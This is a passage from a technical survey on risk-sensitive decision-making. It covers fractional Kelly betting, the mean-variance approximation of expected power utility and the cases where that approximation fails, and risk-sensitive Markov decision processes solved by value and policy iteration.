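The left-hand side is the gap between log wealth after a win and after a loss. Thorp shows that the variance of log growth is the square of this gap times the product of the probabilities of winning and losing, which is 0.24 here. The gap is proportional to c, so the variance is exactly c² times the Kelly variance, as in the Brownian case. At p = −1 it is a quarter of the Kelly variance. The same calculation works for any bet with two outcomes, as long as the optimal stake is not at a limit.

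The economist Paul Samuelson, a long-standing critic of the Kelly strategy, gave a second example, which Ziemba (2016) reports in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*. Three imagined investors, Tom, Dick and Harriet, have exponents of 1/2, 0 and −1. They can hold cash or a stock that is equally likely to turn each dollar into 4 dollars or 25 cents.

| Exponent p | 60/40 bet: stake | growth | variance | Samuelson's stock: share | growth | variance |
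|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.385 | 0.0011 | 0.158 | 1 | 0 | 1.922 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.0201 | 0.0395 | 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.480 |
| −1 | 0.101 | 0.0151 | 0.0099 | 0.222 | 0.164 | 0.120 |

The stakes and growth rates follow the Brownian formulas only approximately. At p = −1, the gambler stakes slightly more than half the Kelly amount on the 60/40 bet and keeps 75.2 per cent of the Kelly growth. Harriet holds slightly less than half the Kelly share of Samuelson's stock and keeps 73.6 per cent.

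Replacing expected power utility with the two-term formula makes little difference in the 60/40 bet, where the stake at p = −1 becomes 0.102. Hakobyan and Lototsky consider an even-money bet that wins with probability 0.75, using γ = 1, which is equivalent to p = −2. The stake falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, and the variance falls by nearly 90 per cent. They put the loss of growth at about 30 per cent, but their figures, 0.13 before and 0.08 after, imply a loss closer to 40 per cent.

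### Growth against security

Investors are more likely to judge safety by the probability of losing money than by the variance of log wealth. In *Growth Versus Security in Dynamic Investment Analysis*, MacLean, Ziemba and Blazenko (1992) weigh growth against such measures, including the probability of ruin. According to Hakobyan and Lototsky's review, each measure has its own efficient frontier. Some strategies on these frontiers change the stake as wealth changes, but certain combinations of growth and security give fractional Kelly.

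Hakobyan and Lototsky use the central limit theorem to show that, over a long run of bets, the chance of ending below the starting level depends on growth divided by its standard deviation, multiplied by the square root of the number of rounds. Halving the Kelly position multiplies growth by about 0.75 and the standard deviation by 0.5, so the ratio rises by about half and a loss becomes less likely.

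A simulation by Ziemba and Hausch, which Ziemba reproduces, lets us check this. In each of 1,000 trials, a gambler starts with 1,000 dollars and makes 700 bets. Every bet has an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake, but the odds range from 1–1 to 5–1.

| Strategy | Lowest | Median | Highest | Trials that failed to end above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | 18 | 17,269 | 483,883 | 130 |
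| Half Kelly | 145 | 8,043 | 111,770 | 46 |

Log growth at the half Kelly median is 73 per cent of that at the Kelly median, close to the 75 per cent in the Brownian formula. The formula also fits the share of gamblers who lost money. Under full Kelly that share was 13 per cent, which puts the starting level about 1.13 standard deviations below the mean of log wealth. Half Kelly raises that distance by half, giving a predicted share of 4.6 per cent, which matches the simulation. Even so, one half Kelly gambler lost more than 85 per cent of their money after 700 favorable bets.

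Further cuts to the fraction add less protection. In a later simulation with 2,000 trials, which Ziemba also reports, the failure rate was 12.4 per cent for Kelly, 3.5 per cent for half Kelly and 2.2 per cent for quarter Kelly. The ratio of growth to standard deviation is (m/s)(1 − c/2), so shrinking the position can't raise it above twice its Kelly value.

### Luenberger's foundation for mean and variance

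So far the variance of log growth has mattered because, together with the mean, it approximates expected power utility, or gives it exactly when log wealth is normal. Luenberger (1993), in *A preference foundation for log mean-variance criteria in portfolio choice problems*, derives a criterion based on the mean and variance without using expected utility. He starts from an investor's preferences over infinite sequences of wealth and assumes that only the tail matters, so changing wealth in any finite number of periods makes no difference to the investor.

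Luenberger extends these preferences from deterministic sequences to random ones, treating sequences as equivalent if they agree with probability one. He considers two classes of utility function. "Simple" functions depend on the limiting behavior of wealth, and under suitable conditions they reduce to a function of expected log return alone. "Compound" functions, as Ziemba explains, depend on log wealth minus its expected growth, and they reduce to a function of the mean and variance of log return.

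The tail of a single sequence can contain information about variance. When returns are independent and identically distributed, log wealth keeps straying from its expected path, and by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest deviations after t periods are close to σ√(2t log log t), where σ is the standard deviation of log return in one period. Anyone who could see the whole sequence could therefore work out σ with certainty.

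Luenberger's theorem justifies the two axes of the growth-variance graph, but it doesn't require a straight-line trade-off between them, so it doesn't determine p. It also makes the demanding assumption that the investor cares only about the tail of the wealth sequence, and so is indifferent to anything that happens in the first thousand years. Merton and Samuelson had objected in 1974 that criteria based on the mean and variance of log wealth are not consistent with expected utility. Ziemba offers the theorem as a reply, but it changes the premises of their objection, because it ranks infinite sequences and they were concerned with wealth at a fixed final date.

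## When does the mean-variance approximation mislead?

The formula J_p ≈ E[F] + (p/2) Var(F) is accurate when the exponent p is close to zero or when risk arrives continuously, in tiny independent steps, as in geometric Brownian motion. J_p adds over independent steps, and in both cases the formula is accurate for each step because p times the step's departure from its mean is small. When neither p nor the steps are small, the formula can lead to the wrong choice.

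### A rare loss

Suppose a gamble raises log wealth by 0.01 with probability 0.999 and lowers it by 3 otherwise. The investor nearly always gains 1 per cent, but one time in a thousand loses 95 per cent of their wealth. F has mean 0.00699 and variance 0.00905, so at p = −1 the two-term score is

0.00699 − 0.00905/2 = 0.0025

An investor who relied on this figure would prefer the gamble to holding cash, which scores zero. The exact calculation is

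E[exp(−F)] = 0.999 e^(−0.01) + 0.001 e³ = 1.00915

so J_p is −log 1.00915, or −0.0091, and the investor should refuse.

The two scores differ because the variance understates the effect of the loss. Apart from its effect on the mean, a loss of 3 adds e³ − 1 − 3, or about 16, to the exponential, but only 3²/2, or 4.5, to its quadratic approximation. Multiplying the difference by the loss's probability, 0.001, gives 0.0116, nearly all of the gap between the scores.

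Higher cumulants close the gap slowly.

| Cumulants included | Score at p = −1 |
|---|---|
| first two | 0.00246 |
| first three | −0.00207 |
| first four | −0.00546 |
| first six | −0.00849 |
| first eight | −0.00906 |
| exact | −0.00910 |

Adding the third cumulant is enough to reverse the decision, but it still leaves more than three quarters of the exact score unexplained. Economists have suggested using higher moments to approximate expected utility since the 1960s. According to Jondeau and Rockinger (2006), the early evidence is rather mixed on whether the extra moments help investors allocate their money.

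The reweighted distribution from the derivation of the variance penalty also shows the problem. At p = −1, reweighting raises the probability of the loss from 0.1 to 2 per cent, which raises the variance almost twentyfold, from 0.009 to 0.177. The two-term formula misses this increase because it uses only the original variance.

The approximation is accurate when the exponent is close to zero. At p = −0.1, the exact score is 0.00649 and the two-term score is 0.00654. The exact score stays positive down to an exponent of about −0.69, but the two-term score stays positive down to −1.54. Investors with exponents between those values, or relative risk aversion between about 1.7 and 2.5, would mistakenly take the gamble if they used the approximation.

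According to Ziemba, Samuelson showed in 1970 that the mean and variance of log wealth give an accurate approximation when uncertainty is small and the distributions are compact (the outcomes lie in a bounded range). *Quadratic Approximations of the Portfolio Selection Problem* later derived quadratic approximations for returns with infinite means and variances. The rare loss has a small variance and a bounded range, but the two-term formula still fails for it, because the formula is reliable only when the range is small compared with 1/|p|.

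### Small steps and jumps

Dividing time more finely makes the formula accurate only if the possible gains and losses in each period shrink too. If we replace one toss of the coin that doubles or halves wealth with n tosses, each of which changes log wealth by log 2/√n in either direction, the total variance stays at 0.480, while the total fourth cumulant, −0.462/n, disappears as n grows. Suppose we also split the rare-loss example into n shorter periods. In each one the investor gains 0.01/n, except that with probability 0.001/n they lose 3. The loss becomes less likely in each period but stays the same size, so the total fourth cumulant does not disappear.

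| Steps, n | Coin, exact score at p = −1 | Rare loss, exact score at p = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2231 | −0.0091 |
| 4 | −0.2356 | −0.0091 |
| 100 | −0.2400 | −0.0091 |
| limit | −0.2402 | −0.0091 |
| two-term formula | −0.2402 | 0.0025 |

As the steps get shorter, the coin's exact score approaches the two-term mean-variance value, as it would at any other exponent, but the approximation error for the rare loss does not go away.

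The limit of the second gamble is a jump process. Suppose log wealth has drift g and variance v per unit of time between jumps, and that independent jumps of size b arrive λ times per unit of time on average. Then the objective per unit of time is

g + (p/2)v + λ(e^(pb) − 1)/p

The last term expands to λb + (p/2)λb² + (p²/6)λb³ + …, so jumps contribute to every cumulant. Trading more often cannot remove the error, because the formula does not depend on the length of a trading period. If there are no jumps and g and v are constant, only the first two terms remain and the approximation is exact, as it is for geometric Brownian motion.

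Merton (1976), in *Option pricing when underlying stock returns are discontinuous*, draws the same distinction. A price that follows a continuous path can change only slightly in a short interval, while a price that can jump has a positive probability of a very large change in any interval, however short. Stock price data contain far more outliers than a log-normal model with constant variance would produce, which Merton regards as preliminary evidence that jumps exist.

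Merton also describes an investor who faces a similar rare loss. The investor sells options on a stock and hedges by holding some of the stock, in the proportion given by the Black-Scholes formula, which assumes that the stock's price never jumps. Most of the time, the investor earns slightly more than the position's average return, but when the stock does jump, the investor loses a comparatively large amount. Merton finds that, in general, entering a higher variance into the formula would not have protected the seller against this loss, however large the variance, as long as it was finite.

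### The effect on a portfolio

An investor who can choose the size of a position has some protection against this error. Take the earlier risky asset, with an expected excess return of 5 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent. Now suppose that part of its risk comes from crashes that halve its price, once every twenty years on average. To keep the expected return and variance the same, let the excess return between crashes be 7.5 per cent, with a volatility of 16.6 per cent. The objective above the safe rate is then

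0.075x − (1 − p)(0.0275)x²/2 + 0.05((1 − x/2)^p − 1)/p

where x is again the share of wealth in the asset. The table compares the best share under this objective with the share that maximises its two-term approximation.

| Exponent p | Best share without crashes | Best share with crashes | Two-term choice with crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125% | 97% | 97% |
| −1 | 62.5% | 53% | 54% |
| −4 | 25% | 22% | 24% |

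At p = 0 the last two columns agree because both choices maximise expected log wealth. The Kelly share is still more than a fifth below m/s², because that formula assumes an asset without jumps. At negative exponents the two-term choice is only slightly too large, because a more risk-averse investor holds less of the asset. A crash costs the investor with p = −4 only about 11 per cent of their wealth, so p times the change in log wealth is less than ½. The rare loss is more dangerous because the investor must take the whole gamble or none of it.

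The result that the exponent scales the Kelly portfolio without changing its mix can also fail when an asset can crash. Suppose the investor can hold both versions of the asset, with and without crashes, and their risks are independent. The best shares are then those in the second and third columns. The Kelly investor holds 77 cents in the asset with crashes for each dollar in the one without, and the investor with p = −4 holds 88 cents, so the second portfolio is not a fixed fraction of the first.

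### A possible gain that lowers the score

The approximation can also err in the other direction. Let F be 0 or 10 with equal chance, and compare it with a sure 0. The gamble can only help, so any decision-maker who prefers more reward to less should take it. This principle is called dominance. At p = −1 the mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so the two-term score is 5 − 12.5 = −7.5, well below the sure reward's score of zero. The exact score is

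−log((1 + e^(−10))/2) = 0.69

J_p never violates dominance, because exp(pF)/p increases with F for every nonzero exponent. The two-term score does because it penalizes variance, which unusually high rewards increase just as unusually low ones do. Here reweighting makes the high outcome very unlikely and reduces the variance from 25 to less than 0.005, so using the original variance greatly exaggerates the penalty.

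Including more cumulants makes the answer worse. The third and fifth cumulants are zero, so they don't change the score, but adding the fourth brings it to 44.6 and adding the sixth brings it to −302.6. The cumulant series for this gamble converges only when |p| < π/10, or about 0.31, so it diverges at p = −1, even though the exact objective is finite and smooth there.

This case is extreme, since a reward of 10 in log wealth would multiply the investor's money by 22,026, but smaller gains can cause the same problem. Raising an outcome lowers the two-term score once the outcome is more than 1/(−p) above the mean, which is also where the quadratic utility of Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz stops rising. This limit is 1 at p = −1 and 0.1 at p = −10, and stocks could easily exceed the smaller limit in a good year.

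In 1969 the insurance theorist Karl Borch used dominance to argue against mean-variance analysis in general. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate the argument with two lottery tickets. Each has an even chance of losing 5, but otherwise A pays 25 and B pays 45. A has mean 10 and variance 225, and B has mean 20 and variance 625. Someone who claims to be indifferent between all gambles with those means and variances must be indifferent between the tickets, although B is plainly better.

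If we treat the payoffs as F, the two-term formula gives both tickets a score of 4.375 at p = −0.05. The exact scores are 4.83 for A and 7.29 for B. The approximation is inaccurate here because the payoffs are large enough that p times a typical deviation is not small, even though p is.

Borch concluded that indifference curves over mean and variance cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley consider this too strong, since a rational person may still be indifferent between some pairs of gambles with the stated means and variances. For example, a normal reward with mean 10 and variance 225 and one with mean 20 and variance 625 both have an exact score of 4.375 at p = −0.05. The paradox therefore rules out a ranking by mean and variance for all distributions, but normal distributions can still be ranked this way.

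### Why a longer horizon does not help

Merton and Samuelson argued in a 1972 working paper, later published as Merton and Samuelson (1974), *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*, that even a patient investor cannot rank policies by the mean and variance of log wealth alone. The two-term formula is exact for normal rewards, but the sum of many independent steps is only approximately normal, by the central limit theorem.

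The article answered Hakansson (1971), *Multi-period mean-variance analysis*, in a debate about whether long-term investors should use the mean and variance of the average compound return. According to Ziemba, it also pointed out mathematical errors in Hakansson's work. Samuelson had already criticised using the law of large numbers to recommend maximum growth to every investor, and the article called the argument from the central limit theorem a subtler fallacy.

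To see where that argument fails, let F_T be log wealth after T independent periods, each with mean μ and variance σ². The central limit theorem concerns the standardised variable

Z_T = (F_T − μT)/(σ√T)

whose distribution approaches a standard normal as T grows. The theorem describes outcomes within a fixed number of standard deviations of the mean, and so deviations of F_T of order √T. The objective, however, depends on

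exp(pF_T) = exp(pμT) exp(pσ√T Z_T)

The coefficient on Z_T also grows with T, which puts more and more weight on the tail of Z_T's distribution. It is therefore a mistake to replace that distribution with its normal limit first and only then let T go to infinity in the coefficient. The two limits cannot be taken separately, because the same T appears in both.

The mean-variance approximation's error per period stays the same however long the investor waits, because every cumulant of F_T grows in proportion to T. For example, the skewness of Z_T shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but the expansion of log E[exp(pF_T)] multiplies it by (pσ√T)³/6, so the skewness term grows in proportion to T, as do the mean and variance terms.

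After 10,000 rounds of the rare loss, log wealth has a mean of 69.9, a standard deviation of 9.5 and a skewness of only −0.32, so its distribution looks fairly normal. Yet at p = −1 the two-term score is 24.6 and the exact score is −91.0.

The outcomes that determine the exact score have log wealth near −499, about 60 standard deviations below the mean. They involve roughly 199 losses, compared with an expected 10. Their probability is about e^(−408), ignoring factors that matter little on this scale, but under the normal approximation it is near e^(−1788). The factor exp(−F) multiplies this probability by e^499. The result is about e^91, which matches the exact score, but it is negligible if the normal approximation is used.

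Large deviations theory studies how fast probabilities of this kind, the chances of a departure of order T, shrink as T grows. *Solutions of max-plus linear equations and large deviations* studies both the long-run growth of expected power utility and the probability that log wealth per unit of time exceeds a given level. *Portfolios and risk premia for the long run* (2012) uses a heuristic argument from the same theory to find candidates for the best long-run portfolio.

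The log-normal approximation and its mean-variance frontier are legitimate in the limit that Merton and Samuelson consider. They keep the horizon fixed and divide it into more and more independent intervals, so that the risk in each interval shrinks. This corresponds to the coin column of the earlier table, where the exponent stays fixed but the steps shrink. Separation theorems also hold in this limit, so investors with different attitudes to risk can all build their portfolios from the same few funds. Merton later stressed that the continuous-trading solution approximates trading at short intervals only if prices follow continuous paths.

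The formula also becomes accurate over a long horizon if the exponent shrinks as the horizon grows. Suppose an investor maximises the mean of the average growth rate F_T/T minus k/2 times its variance. This expression equals

(1/T)(E[F_T] − (k/(2T)) Var(F_T))

so the investor uses the two-term formula with p = −k/T. The error per period then disappears as T grows, but so does the investor's aversion to risk in log wealth. An investor whose exponent is fixed at −1 does not have these preferences.

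Hakansson's measure, the average compound return, is W^(1/T) − 1, so maximising its expected value is the same as maximising expected power utility with exponent 1/T. *Compound-Return Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios Never Risk Ruin* continues this work, finding that, over many periods, the portfolios that maximise expected power utility closely or exactly match those that are efficient in the mean and variance of average compound return. Merton and Samuelson criticise the converse inference, that a long horizon justifies a mean-variance ranking for any investor with a fixed exponent.

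### How small must the exponent be?

For any fixed horizon of T rounds, the two-term formula becomes accurate as p goes to zero, but its error in total log wealth is roughly proportional to p²T. Keeping the error the same size over a horizon a hundred times longer therefore requires an exponent about a tenth as large. In the 60/40 bet with a stake of one tenth, the error in the investor's certainty equivalent reaches 1 per cent after about 175 rounds at p = −1 and after more than 15,000 rounds at p = −0.1.

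If periods are independent, a fixed policy's exact and approximate scores both grow in proportion to T. The total error grows too, but the approximation misranks fixed policies over a long horizon only if it misranks them over a single period. Correlation between periods complicates this because the asymptotic variance must then include it.

Bielecki and colleagues give a second warning besides the dependence of the error on time. Because of the higher-order terms, the growth-variance frontier computed from the solutions for different exponents may differ from the true one. In their interest-rate example they estimate the asymptotic variance from the gap between the growth rate and the score. With the exponent p, their estimate is

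2(growth rate − score)/(−p)

This variance estimate is exact for geometric Brownian motion. For the rare loss at p = −1, it is 2(0.00699 + 0.00910) = 0.032, more than three times the true variance of 0.00905. The estimate treats the whole gap as variance, although most of it comes from higher cumulants. Plotting the estimate would place the gamble much too far to the right on the growth-variance graph.

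### A slope that appears to diverge

A recent result seems to cast doubt on the variance penalty even for very small exponents. Gwee and Zervos (2025), in *A risk-sensitive ergodic singular stochastic control problem*, study a central bank that wants to keep the logarithm of an exchange rate near a target. The bank bears a cost when the rate strays and a cost proportional to the size of each intervention. Its best policy is to leave the rate alone inside a band and push it back only at the edges. According to one of the paper's lemmas, the slope of the bank's minimal score with respect to theta, the risk parameter, becomes infinite as theta goes to zero. If so, the score would have no finite variance penalty.

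The meaning of that slope depends on how the score is scaled. The bank minimises the long-run limit of

(1/(theta T)) log E[exp(theta C_T)]

where C_T is its total cost up to time T. This is J_p per unit of time in the cost convention, already divided by theta, so its slope at zero should be half the asymptotic variance of the cost. An infinite slope would therefore conflict with a finite variance.

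The paper's own equations show that the slope is finite. Its formula for the slope has a factor of 1/theta in front of an integral, which seems to explain the divergence. But the integral shrinks in proportion to theta, because of the way the paper scales the function inside it. The two factors cancel and leave

slope = ½ × average of s²(w′)²

Here s is the volatility of the log exchange rate, and w′ is the effect of a small change in the rate on the bank's future costs. Gwee and Zervos assume that s² is below some constant C and that the cost per unit of intervention is below K. They also prove that the absolute value of w′ never exceeds this unit cost. The slope is therefore at most CK²/2 for every theta, and the lemma's claim of divergence is wrong.

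For example, let the rate follow a Brownian motion with s = 1, let a distance x from the target cost 0.75x² per unit of time, and let each unit of intervention cost 1. At theta = 0, the best band runs from −1 to 1 and the average cost is 0.75. Inside the band, w′ = 1.5x − 0.5x³ and the rate is uniformly distributed. The average of (w′)² is 0.486, so the slope is half that, 0.243, which is below the bound of 0.5. At theta = 0.1, risk aversion raises the bank's score by only about 0.024.

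The bound also contradicts the lemma's claim that the band widens as theta rises when volatility and the cost of intervention are constant. Differentiating the paper's condition for the upper edge shows that the edge moves outwards only if the slope exceeds s²K²/2, where K is now the constant cost. The slope is always smaller than that, so the band narrows. In the example, each edge initially moves inwards at a rate of 0.17 per unit of theta.

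## How is the objective optimised over many steps?

When returns are independent and the share invested is constant, the investor faces the same problem every period and can reuse the same solution. Often, though, a decision also affects the situation in which the next one is made. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system is in some state i, the decision-maker picks an action a and receives a reward r(i, a), and the system moves to state j with probability P_ij(a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

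The total reward F is the sum of the rewards over all steps. A policy is a plan for choosing actions. A stationary policy chooses each action based only on the current state, using the same rule at every step.

### Why past rewards drop out

Howard and Matheson founded this branch of the subject in 1972 with *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. They assumed that if every prize in a lottery rises by the same amount, the certainty equivalent rises by that amount too. They called this assumption the delta property (*[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024)).

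The assumption leaves very little choice of utility function. Adding c to every prize has the same effect as replacing U(x) with U(x + c), so under the delta property the two functions must rank all lotteries in the same way. That happens only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant:

U(x + c) = a(c)U(x) + b(c)

Differentiating with respect to x, and choosing units so that U′(0) = 1, gives

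U′(x + c) = U′(x)U′(c)

The only continuous functions that turn sums into products like this are exponentials. So U′(x) = exp(px) for some p, and U is linear if p = 0 and exponential otherwise.

In a problem with many steps, the reward collected so far is a sure amount added to every remaining outcome. Under the delta property, it changes every plan's score by the same amount, so it cannot affect which plan is best. A decision-maker whose utility function lacks this property has to keep track of it. Bäuerle and Rieder handle this general case in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* by adding the accumulated cost to the state.

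They also study power utility of the total cost, whereas the power utility used so far applies to wealth, whose logarithm accumulates. For convex power functions, and under conditions that keep the process returning to its states, they find that the minimal average cost equals the risk-neutral one. This makes sense because a power function responds to proportional differences, and a total over T steps typically fluctuates by order √T, which becomes negligible relative to the total as T grows. Exponential utility responds to absolute differences, so its effect persists however long the process runs.

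### Working backwards

Let V_n(i) be the best achievable J_p when n steps remain and the system is in state i. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the expected value of exp(pF) splits into a factor for the current reward and an average over the next state. Taking logarithms and dividing by p gives

V_n(i) = max over a of { r(i, a) + (1/p) log Σ_j P_ij(a) exp(pV_(n−1)(j)) }

with V_0 = 0. The second term is the certainty equivalent of a one-step lottery whose prizes are the scores of the possible next states. Near p = 0 it is approximately the mean of those scores plus p/2 times their variance. The decision-maker therefore pays a penalty at each step for how much the next state may change their prospects, including all the later rewards that depend on it.

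Value iteration starts from V_0 and applies the formula repeatedly. Howard and Matheson use it for processes of finite length, including those whose rewards and probabilities change over time. The lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* write the same recursion for costs and point out that it looks like ordinary dynamic programming with exp(theta c)P_ij in place of the transition probability P_ij. The rows of the new matrix generally do not sum to one.

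### Long horizons and the largest eigenvalue

For a fixed stationary policy, let r_i be the reward in state i and let Q be the matrix with entries exp(p r_i)P_ij. Each extra step multiplies the expected exponentials by Q, so after T steps E[exp(pF)] is a sum of entries of the matrix power Q^T. If every state can lead to every other and the chain has no fixed cycle, the theory of positive matrices (Perron–Frobenius theory) implies that this sum grows in proportion to Λ^T, where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of Q. The long-run score per step is therefore

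(1/p) log Λ

A chain with two states shows what this formula captures. The reward is +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, and the chain stays where it is with probability 0.9. In the long run it spends half its time in each state, so the mean reward is 0 and the variance of a single reward is 1. But the rewards are strongly correlated. Two rewards k steps apart have correlation 0.8^k, so the asymptotic variance is

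1 + 2(0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 1 + 2 × 4 = 9

The matrix Q has diagonal entries 0.9e^p and 0.9e^(−p) and determinant 0.8, which gives

Λ = 0.9 cosh p + √(0.81 cosh² p − 0.8)

| Exponent p | Exact score per step | Two terms, variance 9 | Two terms, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.0449 | −0.045 | −0.005 |
| −0.1 | −0.384 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| −1 | −0.897 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

Ignoring the correlation makes the estimated penalty nine times too small at p = −0.01. With the asymptotic variance, the two-term formula is accurate at p = −0.01 but overstates the penalty by 17 per cent at p = −0.1. At p = −1 it gives −4.5, although no step yields less than −1.

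The formula fails at exponents closer to zero here than it would for independent rewards of the same size, because the chain stays in each state for ten steps on average. A typical run in the bad state therefore loses about 10, and p times that loss has a magnitude of about 1 at p = −0.1. The cumulant series for this chain converges only when |p| is below about 0.11.

Value iteration finds the exact figure quickly. At p = −1, starting in the bad state, adding a third step to the horizon changes the score by −0.8983 and adding a fourth changes it by −0.8968, close to the limit of −0.8966.

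### Improving a policy

When there are actions to choose from, the best score per step, g, satisfies

g + v(i) = max over a of { r(i, a) + (1/p) log Σ_j P_ij(a) exp(p v(j)) }

where v(i) measures how favorable it is to be in state i. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz print the corresponding equation for costs without its logarithm, so readers should restore it before using their version.

Howard and Matheson solve the infinite-horizon problem by policy iteration. The decision-maker starts with any stationary policy and computes its largest eigenvalue, which gives g. The logarithm of the matching eigenvector, divided by p, gives v. The decision-maker then checks in each state whether another action would increase the right-hand side of the equation, switches to it if so, and repeats the calculation. The policy is optimal once no switch in any state would increase the right-hand side.

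Suppose the controller of the two-state chain can pay a fee of 1 in the bad state to raise the chance that the next state is good from 0.1 to 0.5. Policy iteration starts from the policy of never paying and compares the fee with the value of the better odds.

| Exponent p | Advantage of the good state, v | Value of the better odds | Best score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 9.10 | 2.93 | 0.318 |
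| −1 | 4.05 | 0.57 | −0.897 |

The controllers with exponents of 0 and −0.1 pay the fee whenever they are in the bad state. The controller with p = −1 never does, even though paying would raise the average reward from 0 to 0.5. The repair fails half the time, and this controller is so risk-averse that it gives most weight to the sequences in which it pays repeatedly and still receives −1. If it always paid, its score would fall to −1.318.

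### When the starting state matters

The eigenvalue formula is less simple when the chain can leave some states for good. Suppose a faulty machine loses 1 per step, and the fault has a 0.1 chance of clearing permanently in each step, after which the machine earns and loses nothing. The expected total loss is 10, so a risk-neutral owner has a long-run average loss of zero. Q has eigenvalues 0.9e^(−p) and 1. At p = −1, the larger eigenvalue is 2.45, and the score per step is −0.895 if the machine starts with the fault and zero if it starts without it.

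The fault survives each further step with probability only 0.9, but at p = −1 each further loss multiplies exp(pF) by e, which more than offsets the factor of 0.9. The score per step is zero from both starting states only if p is above log 0.9, about −0.105. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz explain that many existence proofs for the long-run problem therefore require an exponent close to zero as well as a chain that mixes well.

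Recent work relaxes other conditions. *Long run control of nonhomogeneous Markov processes* (2025) proves that suitable optimality equations have solutions even when the transition probabilities change over time, and that the best long-run score varies continuously with the exponent. Anugu and Pang, in *Ergodic Risk Sensitive Control of Diffusions under a General Structural Hypothesis*, study systems that move continuously under Brownian noise. They assume that the possible states divide into a region where the system tends to drift back and a region where the running cost grows without limit, and prove that a stationary policy then does as well as any policy that uses the system's whole history. They were motivated partly by networks of queues with many servers, where neither property necessarily holds everywhere.

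### Why a variance penalty has no such recursion

A decision-maker might prefer to penalise the variance of F directly, since the variance is easier to explain than an exponential. But the variance of a total does not split into separate problems for each later state. Once the first outcome is known, the variance of F has two parts:

Var(F) = average remaining variance + variance of the updated mean

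The updated mean is the expected total given the first outcome. Its variance depends on how much this mean differs between outcomes, which depends in turn on the plan for each outcome. So the best action after a gain depends on what the decision-maker would have done after a loss.

Suppose the first period adds 1 or −1 to the total with equal chance. The decision-maker can then take a bet that adds 0.8 or −0.4, also with equal chance. The decision-maker maximises the two-term score at p = −1, which is the mean minus half the variance. On its own, the bet has mean 0.2 and variance 0.36, so it scores 0.02 and is worth taking.

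| Plan for the bet | Mean | Variance | Two-term score | Exact J_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never take it | 0 | 1 | −0.500 | −0.434 |
| always take it | 0.2 | 1.36 | −0.480 | −0.404 |
| take it only after a gain | 0.1 | 1.39 | −0.595 | −0.430 |
| take it only after a loss | 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.395 | −0.408 |

Before the first period, the best plan by the two-term score is to take the bet only after a loss, because the bet then raises the lower of the two updated means and brings them closer together. After a gain, however, the decision-maker faces only the bet. Taking it scores 0.02 and refusing scores zero, so they want to abandon the plan. Such a plan is called time-inconsistent. The exact objective avoids this conflict, because its best plan is always to take the bet, and that remains the best choice at each later decision.

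Some authors avoid the difficulty by penalising the variance of each step's reward instead of the variance of the total. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe one such criterion by Xia (2020), which averages the reward minus a multiple of its squared distance from the long-run mean. It depends only on how often each reward occurs, so it gives the two-state chain the same score as a series of independent coin tosses paying +1 or −1. By contrast, the risk-sensitive score at p = −0.1 is −0.384 for the chain and −0.050 for the coin tosses. Xia's criterion still has no ordinary optimality equation, because the long-run mean inside the square depends on the policy.

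### Equilibrium plans for log returns

Cao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets*, describe a classification of decision-makers with inconsistent plans that goes back to Strotz (1955). In the example above, a naive decision-maker plans to refuse the bet after a gain but then takes it. A precommitted one sticks to the original plan, knowing that it will later look wrong. A sophisticated one cannot commit but foresees the change of mind, so looks for a plan they will have no reason to abandon. Economists call such a plan an equilibrium because the decision-maker's present and future selves act like players in a game. In this example, the equilibrium is always to take the bet.

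Dai, Jin, Kou and Xu apply this idea to portfolios in *A Dynamic Mean-Variance Analysis for Log Returns*. At each date t, their investor wants to maximise

E_t[log W_T] − (γ/2)Var_t[log W_T]

where the subscript means that the investor uses everything known at t. This is the two-term formula with p = −γ. For a safe asset and a stock that follows geometric Brownian motion, the equilibrium share in the stock is

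m / ((1 + γ)s²)

This constant share also maximises power utility with relative risk aversion 1 + γ. An investor who could commit would get a higher two-term score at the outset by planning to hold less stock after gains, much as in the two-period example. Without commitment, the investor has to give up that advantage to have a plan they will follow.

The equilibrium no longer matches the power-utility solution when prices can jump. Dai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Robo-Advising*, derive the equilibrium for this case and compare the two. If a jump changes log wealth by b, the equilibrium condition has 1 + pb where the power-utility condition has the factor exp(pb). For the asset that halves in price once every twenty years on average, the equilibrium is therefore exactly the two-term choice computed earlier. An investor with p = −4 holds 24 per cent in the asset, compared with 22 per cent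 under power utility.

Dai and colleagues designed their method for automated financial advice, where a client may not know what a utility function is but can say what annual return they want. In the model without jumps, the target return determines the exponent. If g is the desired growth above the safe rate, the fraction of the Kelly position is

c = 1 − √(1 − 2g/(m/s)²)

and p = 1 − 1/c. With the earlier excess return of 5 per cent, volatility of 20 per cent and safe rate of 2 per cent, a client who wants expected log growth of 4 per cent a year gets c = 0.4 and p = −1.5. No negative exponent delivers growth of 5.125 per cent or more, since that is the Kelly rate. Dai and colleagues also want the advice to be time-consistent so that it doesn't confuse clients. Other things being equal, a client with ten years left then receives the same advice whether they have just joined or joined ten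 years ago.

Cao and colleagues replace the mean of log returns with an exponential utility of log returns, and still subtract a multiple of the variance. Only the variance term makes this investor's plans inconsistent over time. Because of it, the equilibrium satisfies a pair of linked equations that standard existence theorems do not cover when market conditions vary. They prove that a solution exists if shocks to the stock price are uncorrelated with shocks to market conditions, or if the investor faces a limit on positions. For other cases they construct an approximate equilibrium, whose error shrinks with the square of the correlation.

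### What discounting does to the exponent

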